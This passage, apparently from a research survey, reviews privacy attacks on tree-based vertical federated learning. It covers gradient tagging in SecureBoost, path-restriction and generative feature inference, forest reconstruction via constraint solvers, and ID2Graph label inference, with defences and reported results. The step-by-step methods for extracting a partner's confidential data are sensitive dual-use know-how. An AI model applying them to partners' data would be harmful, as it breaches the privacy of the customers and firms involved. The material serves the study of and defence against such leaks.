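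In the example, the bank could give A the tag 1, B the tag 2, C the tag 4, and so on up to 128 for H, so that each tag occupies its own binary digit. The encrypted sum for "spend below 200" then comes back with a tag total of 3, which only A and B can produce. The seven cuts have totals of 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and 127, so the bank learns the complete order in the first tree, narrowing the 576 possibilities to one.

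Using one binary digit per customer quickly uses up the 960 bits. To tag more customers, Weng and colleagues put them into groups and use a larger number base, so that one digit counts how many members of a group are in the sum. In base 16, a digit can count up to 15. Each tag also carries a random number that helps identify the member. In their example, two customers have the hexadecimal tags 30001 and 20010, which add up to 50011. The last two digits show that the sum includes one customer from each group, and the leading 5 is the sum of their random numbers, 3 and 2. If a bucket contains many members of the same group, several combinations may fit and the attack can fail.

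A test of the attack on FATE's implementation used a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, with the passive party holding ten features. The results below are for two of these features, in the setting where the random part of the tags was shorter. The number of customers tagged is calculated from the reported counts and percentages.

| Number base | Customers tagged | Placed correctly, feature with 33 buckets | Placed correctly, feature with 6 buckets |
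|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,860 | 1,860 (100%) | 1,860 (100%) |
| 4 | 2,784 | 2,784 (100%) | 1,470 (53%) |
| 8 | about 4,340 | 2,138 (49%) | 1,121 (26%) |
| 16 | about 6,960 | 2,379 (34%) | 1,509 (22%) |
| 32 | about 11,530 | 2,028 (18%) | 799 (7%) |

With base 2, every placement was correct on all ten features because each tagged customer had their own digit. Weng and colleagues conclude that larger bases place more customers correctly overall, but in their figures this holds only for the two features with more than 30 buckets. For the other eight, which had between two and six buckets, base 2 correctly placed the most customers.

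The 100% therefore applies to about 1,860 customers, roughly 8% of the 24,000 in the training data. But the bank sends new encrypted gradients for every tree, so it can tag a different 1,860 customers each time and cover all 24,000 in 13 trees. Boosted models often have a hundred or more. In random forests where the bank sends the encrypted labels only once, as in Yao and colleagues', it can tag customers only once.

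The protocol pads gradients with zeros, so a bank that sends something else in place of the zeros isn't following it exactly. Weng and colleagues still describe this attacker as semi-honest, because its messages have the right form and the model comes out the same. A contract between firms that forbids altering the gradients would be hard to enforce, because the retailer never sees them.

The bank can tell from the tags which bucket each customer is in, but not the bucket's limits. If it knows the spending of a few customers, perhaps because they are also its employees, it can estimate these limits from the lowest and highest known values in each bucket. In Weng and colleagues' test, five known customers were enough to find between half and all of the limits for features with two to six buckets. For the feature with 33 buckets, five known customers revealed 11% of the limits, 80 revealed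 83%, and 320 revealed all of them.

A substitute model trained on the bank's own data and the recovered buckets reached 81.23% accuracy, the same as the original model, however many known customers the bank had used to estimate the limits. This would be expected, since trees depend only on the order of the values. The retailer's loss is commercial as well as a matter of privacy, because the bank could keep training models with the retailer's data after the contract ended.

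### What coarse buckets and shuffling prevent

Coarse buckets make the recovered information less precise. SecureBoost forms buckets by percentile, so if there are 20 buckets, a customer in the seventh lies roughly between the 30th and 35th percentiles, and the bank can't narrow this down from the root sums. With 256 buckets, each holds about 0.4% of customers.

Larger buckets also hinder an attacker who matches unaltered gradients. If 1,000 customers are split into 20 buckets of 50, there are about 10⁸⁵ possible groups for a given bucket, but a gradient sum and a Hessian sum, as 64-bit numbers, can take at most about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations of values. So even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't identify the group from one tree's sums. Small nodes are much more exposed. In a node with 20 customers and buckets of four, the bank has only 4,845 groups to check.

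Sums from many trees could in principle reveal which customers are in each bucket. The retailer's buckets stay the same while the gradients change, so each tree gives the bank two new equations per bucket. For 1,000 customers, 500 trees would give as many equations as unknowns, but the bank could solve them only if no two customers had identical gradients in every tree and rounding errors were small enough. Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos report no experiment of this kind.

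Coarse buckets are a weaker defense against tags. Weng and colleagues found that the success rate rises with the number of buckets, because fewer customers share each one, but it was still above 50% with about 30 buckets. In base 2, the attack worked perfectly even on a feature with two buckets. With two buckets, the bank learns only which side of one threshold each customer is on, but this may still matter if the threshold separates, say, people with and without missed payments.

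SecureBoost+ shuffles candidate splits, which would hinder the calculation over many trees because the bank couldn't be sure which sums belong to the same bucket from one tree to the next. Shuffling wouldn't stop a bank that uses tags. Each sum covers everyone below a threshold, so the groups on one feature fit inside one another, such as {A}, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. With 20 features and 32 buckets, the bank would receive 620 groups at the root in random order and could sort them into 20 such chains. It wouldn't know which chain represents spend, but it could probably work that out from a few customers whose spending it knows.

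Weng and colleagues doubt that differential privacy would help, because it protects individual records and not the order of the whole dataset. That objection doesn't apply if the retailer randomly moves some customers to the wrong bucket before adding anything up, as FederBoost does. The tags would then reveal the altered bucket, so the bank couldn't be sure of any customer's true position.

The packing that makes SecureBoost+ faster also leaves less room for tags. Chen and colleagues calculate that a packed gradient and Hessian take 147 bits for a million customers. Six such sums can then share the 1,023 available bits, so a 960-bit tag no longer fits. The bank could still hide shorter tags inside the 147 bits. The gradient and Hessian each have 53 binary places, and rounding them to 33 would free 20 bits in each, enough to tag 40 customers per tree. Tagging 24,000 customers would then take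 600 trees instead of 13.

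## Inferring feature values from the finished model and its predictions

Cryptography can hide every message that the parties exchange during training, which blocks attacks that rely on those messages. But Pivot's basic protocol still gives every party the whole tree, and the bank gets a prediction for each applicant. The tree and the predictions both depend on the retailer's data, so the bank may be able to use them to infer how much an applicant spends.

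### One tree and one prediction

*Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* assumes that the bank has only the finished model, the prediction and its own columns about the applicant. The bank may also know the names and ranges of its partner's features, but not how their values are distributed. For a single decision tree, the paper proposes the path restriction attack. In the paper's example, the bank knows that a credit card applicant is 25 and earns 2K, while a fintech company knows the applicant's deposits and online shopping. The tree has five leaves, so five paths lead from the root to a prediction.

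The root splits age at 30. The applicant goes left, which rules out the two paths on the right. The next node splits deposits at 5K, and the bank can't tell which way the applicant goes. The low side has one more test, on income, and the bank knows the result, which rules out a third path. The two remaining paths are on opposite sides of the deposit threshold, and their leaves predict different classes. The bank receives the prediction "class 1", which only the path on the high side can produce, so the applicant's deposits exceed 5K.

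The general procedure has four steps:

1. Mark the root as reachable.
2. Work down the tree. At a node that tests one of the bank's own features, pass the mark only to the child on the applicant's side. At a node that tests a partner's feature, pass it to both children.
3. Of the marked leaves, keep those that predict the class the bank received.
4. If several leaves remain, pick one at random and read off which side of each of the partner's thresholds its path takes.

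The bank visits each node once, so the attack takes almost no time, but it doesn't always reveal something. In the small tree for the eight customers, a spend below 300 leads to a leaf that predicts default. The bank's age split divides everyone else into a younger group, who also get "default", and an older group, who get "no default". If an older applicant gets "default", the bank learns that they spend less than 300. A younger applicant gets "default" on either side of the spend threshold, so the bank learns nothing about their spending.

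The paper measures success with the correct branching rate, the share of inferred feature values that fall on the correct side of the tree's thresholds. If the chosen path crosses four of the partner's thresholds and the applicant's true values are on the guessed side of three, the rate is 75%. Distance from the threshold doesn't affect the rate, so "above 5K" is correct for a deposit of 5,100 and for one of 5 million. Random guesses also get many sides right, so the paper compares the attack with picking a path in the tree at random.

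The researchers trained trees of depth 5 on four public datasets and hid between 10% and 60% of the features from the attacker.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Classes | Correct branching rate as more features are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 20 | 2 | Falls |
| Credit card | 30,000 | 23 | 2 | Falls |
| News popularity | 39,797 | 59 | 5 | Falls |
| Drive diagnosis | 58,509 | 48 | 11 | Stable or slightly higher |

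The attack beat random guessing, but the paper only plots the rates, so the trend is clearer than the size of the advantage. It gives two reasons why the drive data differ. First, a tree uses only informative features, so hiding more columns may not hide anything that the tree tests. Second, each prediction rules out far more paths with 11 classes than with two, because a tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, or about three per class instead of 16. By the same logic, a bank that sorts applicants into ten risk grades would learn more from each prediction than one that only accepts or rejects them.

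### Votes and sums over many trees

A random forest returns the share of trees that voted for each class. If 40 of 100 trees voted for class 1, the bank doesn't know which 40, and there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ possible combinations. The paper treats this as too many to search. The bank can still use its own features to rule out paths in every tree, but it can't carry out step 3.

This protection depends on the trees disagreeing. If all 100 agree, the bank knows what each tree predicted and can run the attack on all of them, then combine the ranges. Even when the vote is split, the attack is easier than the number of combinations suggests, because the applicant's single deposit has to fit the paths in all the trees at once. A program that uses this condition could discard most combinations without checking them one by one, though the paper didn't test such a search.

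Boosted trees may reveal more than forests, because they add up leaf scores, which usually differ, instead of counting votes. The first tree for the eight customers splits spend at 300 and has leaf scores of 0.857 and −0.667. Suppose that the second tree splits spend at 600. The same formula then gives its leaves scores of 0.381 and −0.468, and only three totals are possible:

| Spend | Sum of leaf scores | Predicted probability of default |
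|---|---|---|
| Below 300 | 1.238 | 0.78 |
| 300 to 600 | −0.286 | 0.43 |
| 600 or more | −1.135 | 0.24 |

A bank that knows the model and sees a probability of 0.43 can conclude that the applicant spends between 300 and 600. With a hundred larger trees, many combinations of leaves would give almost the same total, and the bank would have to search for those that fit. The paper tested single trees and forests but not boosted trees.

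### Learning from many predictions

For forests, the paper uses a generative attack, which needs many predictions. The bank can collect these over some weeks. It then trains a neural network, the generator, to guess an applicant's missing features from the known ones and some random numbers. Suppose the model gave the 25-year-old applicant a score of 0.7, and the generator guesses a deposit of 2K. The bank runs the completed record through the model and gets 0.5, so it adjusts the generator to bring the result closer to 0.7. Repeating this for all the saved predictions trains the generator to produce values that would explain the scores.

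To adjust the generator in the right direction, the bank needs to know how a small change in the guess would change the score. A forest can't provide this, because its votes change only when a value crosses a threshold. The bank therefore invents many records, runs them through the forest, and trains a second neural network to give the same answers. This network is differentiable, meaning that its output changes gradually with its input, so the bank can use it in place of the forest to train the generator.

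The researchers tested the attack on forests of 100 trees with a depth of 3. When 10% of the features were unknown (only two features in the bank marketing data), it inferred more than 80% of the branches correctly on the bank marketing and drive datasets. Errors increased with the share of unknown features, but even at 60% the attack was still much more accurate than random guessing. Its accuracy also improved with more saved predictions.

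Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, however. The paper's most detailed breakdown is for a logistic regression model on the bank data, with 40% of the features unknown and all features scaled to run from 0 to 1. The generative attack had a mean squared error of 0.122, about half the 0.246 of random guessing. But the randomness of the guesses adds 1/12 to their mean squared error if they are uniform, or 1/16 if they come from the normal distribution that the paper also uses. An attacker who answered 0.5 every time would avoid this and have an error between 0.16 and 0.18. The generative attack's error was a quarter to a third lower than that.

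When the researchers ran the attack without the bank's own features, the error rose to 0.171, about as bad as always guessing 0.5. The attack therefore depends heavily on correlations between the two parties' features. In the paper's example, a bank that knows someone's income can trust its estimate of their deposits more than its estimate of their shopping, because deposits are more closely related to income.

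### Attacking a single prediction

*Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags, 2022) describes an attack that doesn't need a collection of predictions. It sets every unknown feature to zero, runs the record through the model, and adjusts those features until the score matches the real one. With 90% of the features unknown, its error on two of the four datasets was two to three times lower than that of the 2020 paper's method for logistic regression.

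Jiang and colleagues also considered a bank that doesn't know its partner's part of the model. If the bank knows the partner's data for a few people, such as employees who are customers of both firms, it can train a substitute for that part on their records and scores. Fewer than ten records were enough for logistic regression and fewer than 25 for neural networks. The bank is in a similar position in SecureBoost, but Jiang and colleagues tested only logistic regression and small neural networks. With trees, the bank would need to build a smooth copy of the partner's part from those few records, and neither paper tried this.

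The most successful defences changed the score itself. Returning only the predicted label made the attack much less accurate and didn't affect the model's accuracy. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the scores also worked fairly well. Rounding is less reliable, and the 2020 paper found that it made little difference to the generative attack on logistic regression.

For a single tree, returning only the label doesn't help, because path restriction needs nothing more. It would help a little in the boosted example. Anyone below 300 would get "default" and everyone else "no default", so the bank would learn which side of 300 an applicant is on but nothing about 600.

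Training the model with differential privacy doesn't solve the problem either, because it protects the people in the training data, and the applicant isn't one of them. The parties also can't use it to keep a prediction from revealing an applicant's features. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* points out that the model would then have to give nearly the same answer for everyone.

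### Working back from the training labels

People in the training data are exposed too. With the split at 300, the bank could guess from the labels who went left, and companies that pool their data can do the same deeper in the tree. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one company holds incomes and the labels, a second holds ages and a third holds deposits. One path in the released tree goes through an age split and an income split to a node that splits deposits at 5,000, with class 2 predicted on the low side and class 1 on the high side. If the first two companies pool their data, they can find the people in the training data who reach that node and guess from each person's label which side of 5,000 their deposit is on.

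The first two companies pool what they know and apply the age and income thresholds to their own columns to find exactly which training customers reached the deposit node. Of these customers, those in class 2 probably have deposits of 5,000 or less, and those in class 1 probably have more.

This works only under certain conditions:

- The tree is public, including its thresholds and leaf labels.
- The colluding companies own every feature on the path above the node. If there are only two parties, the bank can do this alone at any node that has none of the retailer's splits above it.
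- One of the colluding companies holds the labels.
- The two leaves have different labels, and most of the customers in each leaf have its label.

The last condition determines how often the guess is right. Suppose 100 customers reach the node. The low side receives 63 from class 2 and 7 from class 1, and the high side receives 24 from class 1 and 6 from class 2. Guessing that a class 2 customer has low deposits is then right for 63 of 69 customers, or 91%, and guessing that a class 1 customer has high deposits is right for 24 of 31, or 77%.

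The method is essentially path restriction with the customer's true label in place of the predicted one. The bank can remove the remaining uncertainty by requesting a prediction for a training customer, since the prediction is the label of the leaf the customer reaches. The parties could agree to limit predictions to new applicants, but a bank often has good reasons to score its existing customers again.

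Companies that don't hold the labels can infer them by reversing the method for inferring feature values. Pivot's enhanced protocol hides thresholds and leaf labels to prevent both kinds of inference.

### Rebuilding the training data from a forest

Outside the vertical setting, researchers have reconstructed whole training sets from released models. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on forests as the scikit-learn library stores them. Each node contains its threshold and the number of training samples from each class that reached it. From one tree, an attacker may learn that two people in class 0 both have the value 0 for two attributes, but not how another tree sorts the same two people. The attack therefore gives all the counts to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that meet a list of conditions.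 The solver looks for a table of people who would fill every leaf of every tree with the right number from each class.

For each test, they drew 100 records from one of three public datasets: criminal records (COMPAS), census incomes (Adult) and credit card defaults. Each record had between 15 and 22 yes-or-no attributes. They matched the reconstructed records with the real ones and counted the wrong attributes. When every tree was trained on all 100 records, the attack reconstructed the records from all three datasets without error from forests of 100 deep trees, in two to three minutes on average. By default, however, scikit-learn uses bagging, which gives each tree its own random sample in which some records appear several times and others not at all. Bagging makes it harder to work out which records trained which tree, and with it the attack recovered 90% to 95% of the attributes, compared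 with 74% to 79% for random guessing.

The attack also worked on larger training sets without bagging. It reconstructed 1,500 COMPAS records without error in about two hours. The running time grew roughly as the number of records to the power of 1.7 for COMPAS and 2.4 for the credit data. If these rates continued up to 30,000 records, the attack would take about two weeks on COMPAS and three and a half years on the credit data. Faster solvers could reduce these times, but for now the attack is a more immediate threat to small training sets.

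A partner in a vertical system has some of this attacker's information, lacks some of it, and has some that the attacker doesn't.

| Information | Attacker on a released forest | Bank under Pivot's basic protocol | Bank under SecureBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | All | All | Only its own |
| Class counts at the nodes | All | Only at nodes below its own splits alone | All, with the customers' IDs |
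| Labels and own columns for each person | None in the main tests | Yes | Yes |

The main obstacle to using this attack on Pivot is that Pivot does not release the counts. Ferry and colleagues leave open whether the attack would work without them. The parties might release similar information later, for example by storing the share of each class in every leaf so that the model can return probabilities. Under SecureBoost, the bank already knows who was in which leaf, so it does not need a solver to work that out.

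The bank's own columns make the attack easier. In a test with bagging, Ferry and colleagues gave the attacker some attributes of every record, and the more attributes it knew, the fewer errors it made on the rest. The bank's columns also come with customer IDs, so the bank could match each reconstructed row to a named customer. Boosted trees can leak in a similar way when the parties hold different people instead of different columns. In that setting, *TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) recovered 73% to 96% of a stroke dataset.

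### Forests trained with differential privacy

*Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) adapts the solver attack to forests with noise in their leaf counts. The attacker knows the trees, the noisy counts and the privacy budget, and looks for the dataset most likely to have produced the trees and counts. The budget is split across all the trees, so with ten trees and ε = 1, each tree gets 0.1. Each count is then off by about 10 on average, which is a lot when 100 people are spread over up to 32 leaves. The table shows the share of attributes that the attack got wrong for ten trees of depth 5.

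| Privacy budget ε | Adult | COMPAS | Credit default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 29% | 32% |
| 1 | 19% | 16% | 24% |
| 5 | 14% | 7% | 18% |
| 10 | 13% | 6% | 16% |
| 30 | 11% | 5% | 13% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 21% | 26% |

At ε = 0.1, the attack did worse than guessing. At ε = 1, which many practitioners would consider strong protection, it beat guessing on all three datasets, though only slightly on the credit data. More trees don't always help the attacker, because each tree then gets a smaller share of the privacy budget. With 30 trees of depth 5 and ε = 1, the attack was worse than guessing on every dataset.

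Gorgé and colleagues conclude that only forests with no useful accuracy resisted the attack completely. Their detailed results include a few exceptions, mostly forests with one tree or with 20 to 30 trees. They measured accuracy on the 100 training records, so the results give little evidence of how well these forests would predict for new customers.

Part of the attack's advantage over the random baseline may also come from general patterns, because the baseline doesn't use how common each attribute is. If 90% of people share a value, a forest can reveal this, and an attacker who then assigns that value to everyone will make far fewer errors without learning anything about any one person. Differential privacy isn't meant to hide such patterns. Comparing the attack with a baseline that uses these frequencies would show how much of the leak concerns individuals.

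These forests use features and thresholds picked at random, independently of the data, so only the leaf counts need noise. SecureBoost and Pivot instead choose the splits with the best scores, which depend on the training data. If the parties wanted the same guarantee for a released tree, they would have to use part of the privacy budget to choose the splits, leaving less for the leaves.

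## Inferring the labels from branch assignments

The retailer never sees a default label and can't read the encrypted gradients from the bank, but it sees which customers fall on each side of its own splits. The training algorithm selects those splits because they separate defaulters from everyone else. In a label inference attack, a passive party follows the protocol but keeps the lists of customer IDs and uses them to infer their labels.

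### One winning split

When the bank reports that it has chosen the cut at 300, the retailer can guess that A, B and C share one label and that D to H share the other. This guess is right for seven of the eight customers, all except F. The retailer can't tell how accurate it is, because the bank chooses the best available cut even if that cut barely separates the two labels.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledged this leak in their SecureBoost proposal, noting that customers in the same leaf very probably belong to the same class. They measured it by leaf purity, the share of customers in a leaf who have its most common label. In the example, the left leaf is 100% pure and the right leaf 80%. Mean purity fell from 81% in the first tree to 67% in the second on one credit dataset, and from 72% to 64% on another.

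These figures are average leaf purities, not success rates for an attacker. In the second dataset, the paper's first tree predicted no defaults and was still right for 78% of the test customers. A purity as low as 72% would be very unlikely if larger leaves had counted for more, so the average probably gives every leaf equal weight. The fall in purity from the first tree to the second is more useful because it suggests that the earliest lists reveal the most.

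Leaf scores would reveal more than the lists. Cheng and colleagues show that if all predictions start at 0.5 and the leaf is large enough that λ barely matters, the share of positive labels in a leaf of the first tree is 0.5 + 0.25*w*, where *w* is the leaf's score. Without λ, the two leaves in the example would have scores of 2 and −1.2, which correctly give shares of 100% and 20%. SecureBoost therefore keeps the leaf scores at the bank.

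### How V-measure scores a guess

The retailer's guess only sorts customers into groups, so a score for it has to work without names for the groups. V-measure, which Rosenberg and Hirschberg introduced in 2007, does this with entropy, the uncertainty about something in bits. A label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label that everyone shares has an entropy of 0. The score combines two quantities:

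$$h = 1 - \frac{H(\text{label} \mid \text{group})}{H(\text{label})}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{H(\text{group} \mid \text{label})}{H(\text{group})}, \qquad V = \frac{2hc}{h+c}$$

Homogeneity, *h*, is the fraction of the labels' entropy that knowing the groups removes. Four of the eight customers defaulted, so the labels start with an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy within {A, B, C} is 0. In the other group, one of the five customers defaulted, so the entropy is 0.722 bits. Weighted by group size, the average is 5/8 × 0.722 = 0.451 bits, so *h* is 1 − 0.451 = 0.549.

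Completeness, *c*, measures how far customers with the same label end up in the same group. Groups of three and five have an entropy of 0.954 bits. The non-defaulters are all in one group, so their entropy is zero. The defaulters, who are half of the customers, are split three to one, which has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The average is 0.406 bits, so *c* = 1 − 0.406/0.954 = 0.575. The V-measure is then 0.56.

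A score of 0.56 may look low for a guess that is right seven times out of eight. The table shows the scores for two equally common labels when mistakes are equally frequent in both groups.

| Customers in the right group | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-measure | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The score is 0 when everyone is in one group, even in a dataset where predicting "nobody defaults" would be 78% accurate. Many tiny groups can score well without linking any customers. Eight groups of one customer each would score 0.5 in the example, so a comparison is only fair if the number of groups is similar.

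### Linking customers who share a leaf

The simplest attack is the union attack. Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Label Leakage in Tree-Based Vertical Federated Learning*, trace it to the SecureBoost paper. The attacker assumes that two customers have the same label if training ever put them in the same node. (The root can't count, since it holds everyone.)

This works for one tree but can fail when a second is added. Suppose the second tree splits spend at 600, so A to F go left and G and H go right. The first tree linked D, E and F with G and H, and the second links D, E and F with A, B and C. This puts all eight customers in a single group, and the V-measure drops from 0.56 to 0. One impure leaf is enough to join two groups that every other tree keeps apart.

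The instance clustering attack groups customers by similarity, which *SecureBoost Hyperparameter Tuning via Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (Ren, Kang and colleagues, 2023) defines as the share of trees in which two customers reach the same leaf. The attacker calculates this for every pair, then divides the customers into as many clusters as there are classes. The attacker needs to know the label of one customer in each cluster, and assigns it to the rest of the cluster.

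| Pair of customers | Same leaf in the first tree (300) | Same leaf in the second tree (600) | Similarity in instance clustering | Link weight in ID2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of A, B, C | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.6 |
| Two of D, E, F | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.6 |
| G and H | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.6 |
| One of A, B, C and one of D, E, F | No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| One of D, E, F and one of G, H | Yes | No | 0.5 | 1.0 |
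| One of A, B, C and one of G, H | No | No | 0 | 0 |

The second tree no longer makes the attack fail, but D, E and F are now equally similar to the customers on either side of them. If the attack grouped them with A, B and C, two customers would be in the wrong group instead of one, and the V-measure would be 0.34.

*Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning*, a 2024 extension from the same group, tested the attack on a synthetic dataset of 2,000 records with two classes and ten features, five for each party. The attack used spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong similarities within them and weak ones between them. With 20 trees of depth 7, it recovered up to 84% of the labels. Guessing would have recovered 50%, because the test sample had equal numbers from each class.

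Ren and colleagues found that the attack leaked less on tasks with more classes, which they attribute to the greater complexity of the models. But they measured leakage by accuracy, and with ten classes guessing is right for only 10% of records. The attack could therefore be less accurate on such a task and still do much better than guessing.

The 2024 paper also measured how much the lists reveal during training, using the mutual information between each tree's leaves and the labels, which is how much knowing a customer's leaf reduces uncertainty about their label. Averaged over ten models of 50 trees, it fell sharply in the first few trees and then fluctuated at a lower level. Ren and colleagues attribute the high initial values to the gradients, whose signs follow the labels closely in the first rounds. Later trees concentrate on the customers whom earlier trees got wrong, so customers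 who share a leaf may have little in common except a similar error.

### ID2Graph

ID2Graph, Takahashi and colleagues' own attack, extends instance clustering by using the features the attacker already has, and it can also give early trees more weight. It needs no known labels, only the lists of IDs, the attacker's features and the number of classes, which a partner would normally know.

In the first step, the attacker draws a graph with one point per customer and links those who share a leaf. Each shared leaf adds to the link's weight:

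$$A_{ij} = \sum_{t} \eta^{\,t-1} \times \big[\, i \text{ and } j \text{ share a leaf in tree } t \,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. For random forests, η is 1, because every tree learns from the labels themselves. For boosting, Takahashi and colleagues set η to 0.6, so the second tree has a weight of 0.6 and the fifth 0.13. This breaks the tie in the table above, because D, E and F have links of 1.0 to G and H but only 0.6 to A, B and C.

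The attacker may not see all the leaves, because the bank can keep the lists from its own last splits to itself. The retailer then has to use the group from before such a split. The phone company, whose features might never be chosen for a split, would see only the groups that the bank sends out for further splitting.

In the second step, the attacker looks for communities, which are groups of customers with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. The Louvain method finds them by maximising a score called modularity, which compares the weight of the links inside the communities with the weight expected if the same customers were linked at random. Each customer starts as a separate community. The method moves each one to the neighbouring community that raises the score most, until no move helps, then treats each community as a single point and repeats the process. In the example,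 splitting the customers into {A, B, C} and {D, E, F, G, H} gives a modularity of 0.20. Keeping D, E and F as a third community gives 0.13, and dividing the customers at 600 gives 0.06.

The third step uses k-means, a clustering method, to reduce the communities to as many groups as there are classes. It places one centre per group, assigns each customer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its customers and repeats. A customer's position combines the attacker's own features, scaled to between 0 and 1, with a community indicator multiplied by 3. Being in different communities adds 18 to the squared distance between two customers, while each feature adds at most 1. The result therefore depends mainly on the communities if the attacker is a retailer with a few columns, but would depend more on the attacker's own data if it had hundreds.

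A large dataset has too many pairs to store; 130,000 customers form more than 8 billion. Takahashi and colleagues therefore cut long lists into pieces of 1,000, link every pair within a piece, and connect each piece to the next with a heavily weighted link. This made the attack feasible on their four largest datasets.

### What ID2Graph recovered

The test used nine public datasets, each split between two parties. For eight of them, each party received a random half of the features. The ninth, Fmnist, contains pictures of clothing, and each party received half of every picture. The models had five trees with a maximum depth of 6. The table shows V-measures averaged over five runs. "Own features" means k-means on the attacker's columns alone, with no information from training.

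| Dataset | Records | Classes | Own features | Union attack, random forest | ID2Graph, random forest | ID2Graph, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastcancer | 569 | 2 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.751 | 0.736 |
| Parkinson | 756 | 2 | 0.091 | 0.035 | 0.349 | 0.224 |
| Obesity | 2,111 | 7 | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.610 | 0.549 |
| Phishing | 11,055 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.196 | 0.352 | 0.342 |
| Avila | 20,867 | 12 | 0.085 | 0.043 | 0.252 | 0.200 |
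| Drive | 58,509 | 11 | 0.283 | 0.181 | 0.729 | 0.660 |
| Fmnist | 60,000 | 10 | 0.431 | 0.133 | 0.525 | 0.513 |
| Fars | 100,968 | 8 | 0.187 | 0.506 | 0.564 | 0.568 |
| Pucrio | 165,632 | 5 | 0.075 | 0.238 | 0.555 | 0.470 |

The column for own features matters most in judging the leak, because the passive party could get that far without taking part in training. On Breastcancer, the attacker's own features already separate the labels well. With two equally common labels, a rise in the score from 0.554 to 0.751 would mean that the share of records in the right group rises from about 91% to 96%. On Fmnist, too, training adds fairly little to what the attacker can infer from its half of each picture. On Drive, Obesity and Pucrio, most of the score comes from the lists. The two-class conversion doesn't apply to these three, so it is hard to say what share of the labels a score of 0.6 or 0.7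 represents.

XGBoost leaked slightly less than the random forest on eight of the nine datasets. The union attack scored 0 against XGBoost on six datasets, and Takahashi and colleagues explain that the attack sometimes puts every sample in the same group. On Fars, the union attack came close to ID2Graph, though its results varied widely between runs. ID2Graph's score on Phishing was 0.352 with a standard deviation of 0.156, so a single run there would be a poor guide to the risk.

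The researchers also varied which features the attacker held, giving it the most informative ones first. ID2Graph beat the other attacks in most cases, but more features did not always help, since uninformative columns can mislead the clustering. Dividing the features randomly in half also represents only one kind of partnership. If the bank had strong features, more of the tree's splits would use them, so the retailer would see fewer final leaves.

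Deeper trees generally made the attack stronger, up to a point. Each further split makes the leaves purer, so customers who share a leaf are more likely to share a label, but it also makes the leaves smaller. The training part of Breastcancer has about 455 records, and a tree of depth 6 has up to 64 leaves, or about seven records per leaf if all are used. In the extreme case, every customer has their own leaf and the graph has no links. Other trees can make up for this if they group the customers differently, so several moderately deep trees are more useful to the attacker than one very deep tree.

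More trees strengthened the attack on random forests, but too many trees weakened it on XGBoost, which fits the fall in mutual information that the 2024 paper measured. This does little to protect the bank, because the retailer can save the lists from the first few trees and ignore the rest. The scores in the table come from models with five trees, far fewer than most models in use have, so they may be too low for forests. Takahashi and colleagues also did not tune the models for accuracy.

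### From groups to names

ID2Graph produces clusters but doesn't tell the attacker which label belongs to which cluster. There are two ways to match labels to clusters when there are two classes, and about 479 million for the 12 classes of the Avila dataset. Ren and colleagues' attack avoids this problem by assuming the attacker already knows one label in each cluster, so an eleven-class task requires the labels of at least eleven people, one from each cluster.

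With two classes, one known label can be enough to infer a label for every customer. Suppose C once told the retailer about defaulting on a bank loan. The retailer then marks A, B and C as defaulters and the others as non-defaulters, and is right about seven of the eight. If the only label it knows is F's, it labels the groups the wrong way round and is right only about F. A customer picked at random has a one in eight chance of being F. With three known labels, the retailer could always avoid this mistake by choosing the group labels that most of them support.

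A partner may be able to infer the labels without knowing any of them. If the retailer knows from published figures that about a fifth of borrowers default, and its two groups hold 20% and 80% of the customers, the smaller group is probably the defaulters. This works badly when the classes are about equally common, or when many customers are in the wrong group.

### Naming labels from a published tree

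Under Pivot's basic protocol, partners have to rebuild the lists of IDs from the published tree and their own columns. But the tree includes the label of each leaf, so they don't have to work out which label each group has.

In Pivot's example of three companies, the label holder can also be the victim. The root of their tree splits age at 30, and everyone older goes to a node that splits deposits at 5,000, with class 2 predicted on the low side and class 1 on the high side. The companies that hold ages and deposits can work together as follows:

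1. The company with the ages applies the age threshold to its own column. All training customers start at the root, so it knows exactly who is over 30.
2. The company with the deposits takes this list and divides it at 5,000.
3. They read the labels off the tree and conclude that those with low deposits are probably in class 2 and the others in class 1.

The guesses are as accurate as the leaves are pure, so a tree deep enough to fit its training data perfectly would reveal all of these labels.

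As in the attack on deposits, the colluding companies must own every feature on the path. With only two parties, the passive party must attack alone, so it can succeed only where every split on the path uses its own features. In the small tree for the eight customers, the retailer could name A, B and C as defaulters. If the bank's age split divides the rest into leaves with different labels, the retailer can't tell which of D to H are in which leaf. An attacker who sees the plain lists in SecureBoost doesn't need to own every feature on the path.

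### When several parties hold labels

So far the labels have belonged to one organisation. *PIVODL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) considers financial firms in the same region that share many customers and each know some of those customers' credit ratings. Every firm then needs label information from the others to score its own splits, which creates two further leaks.

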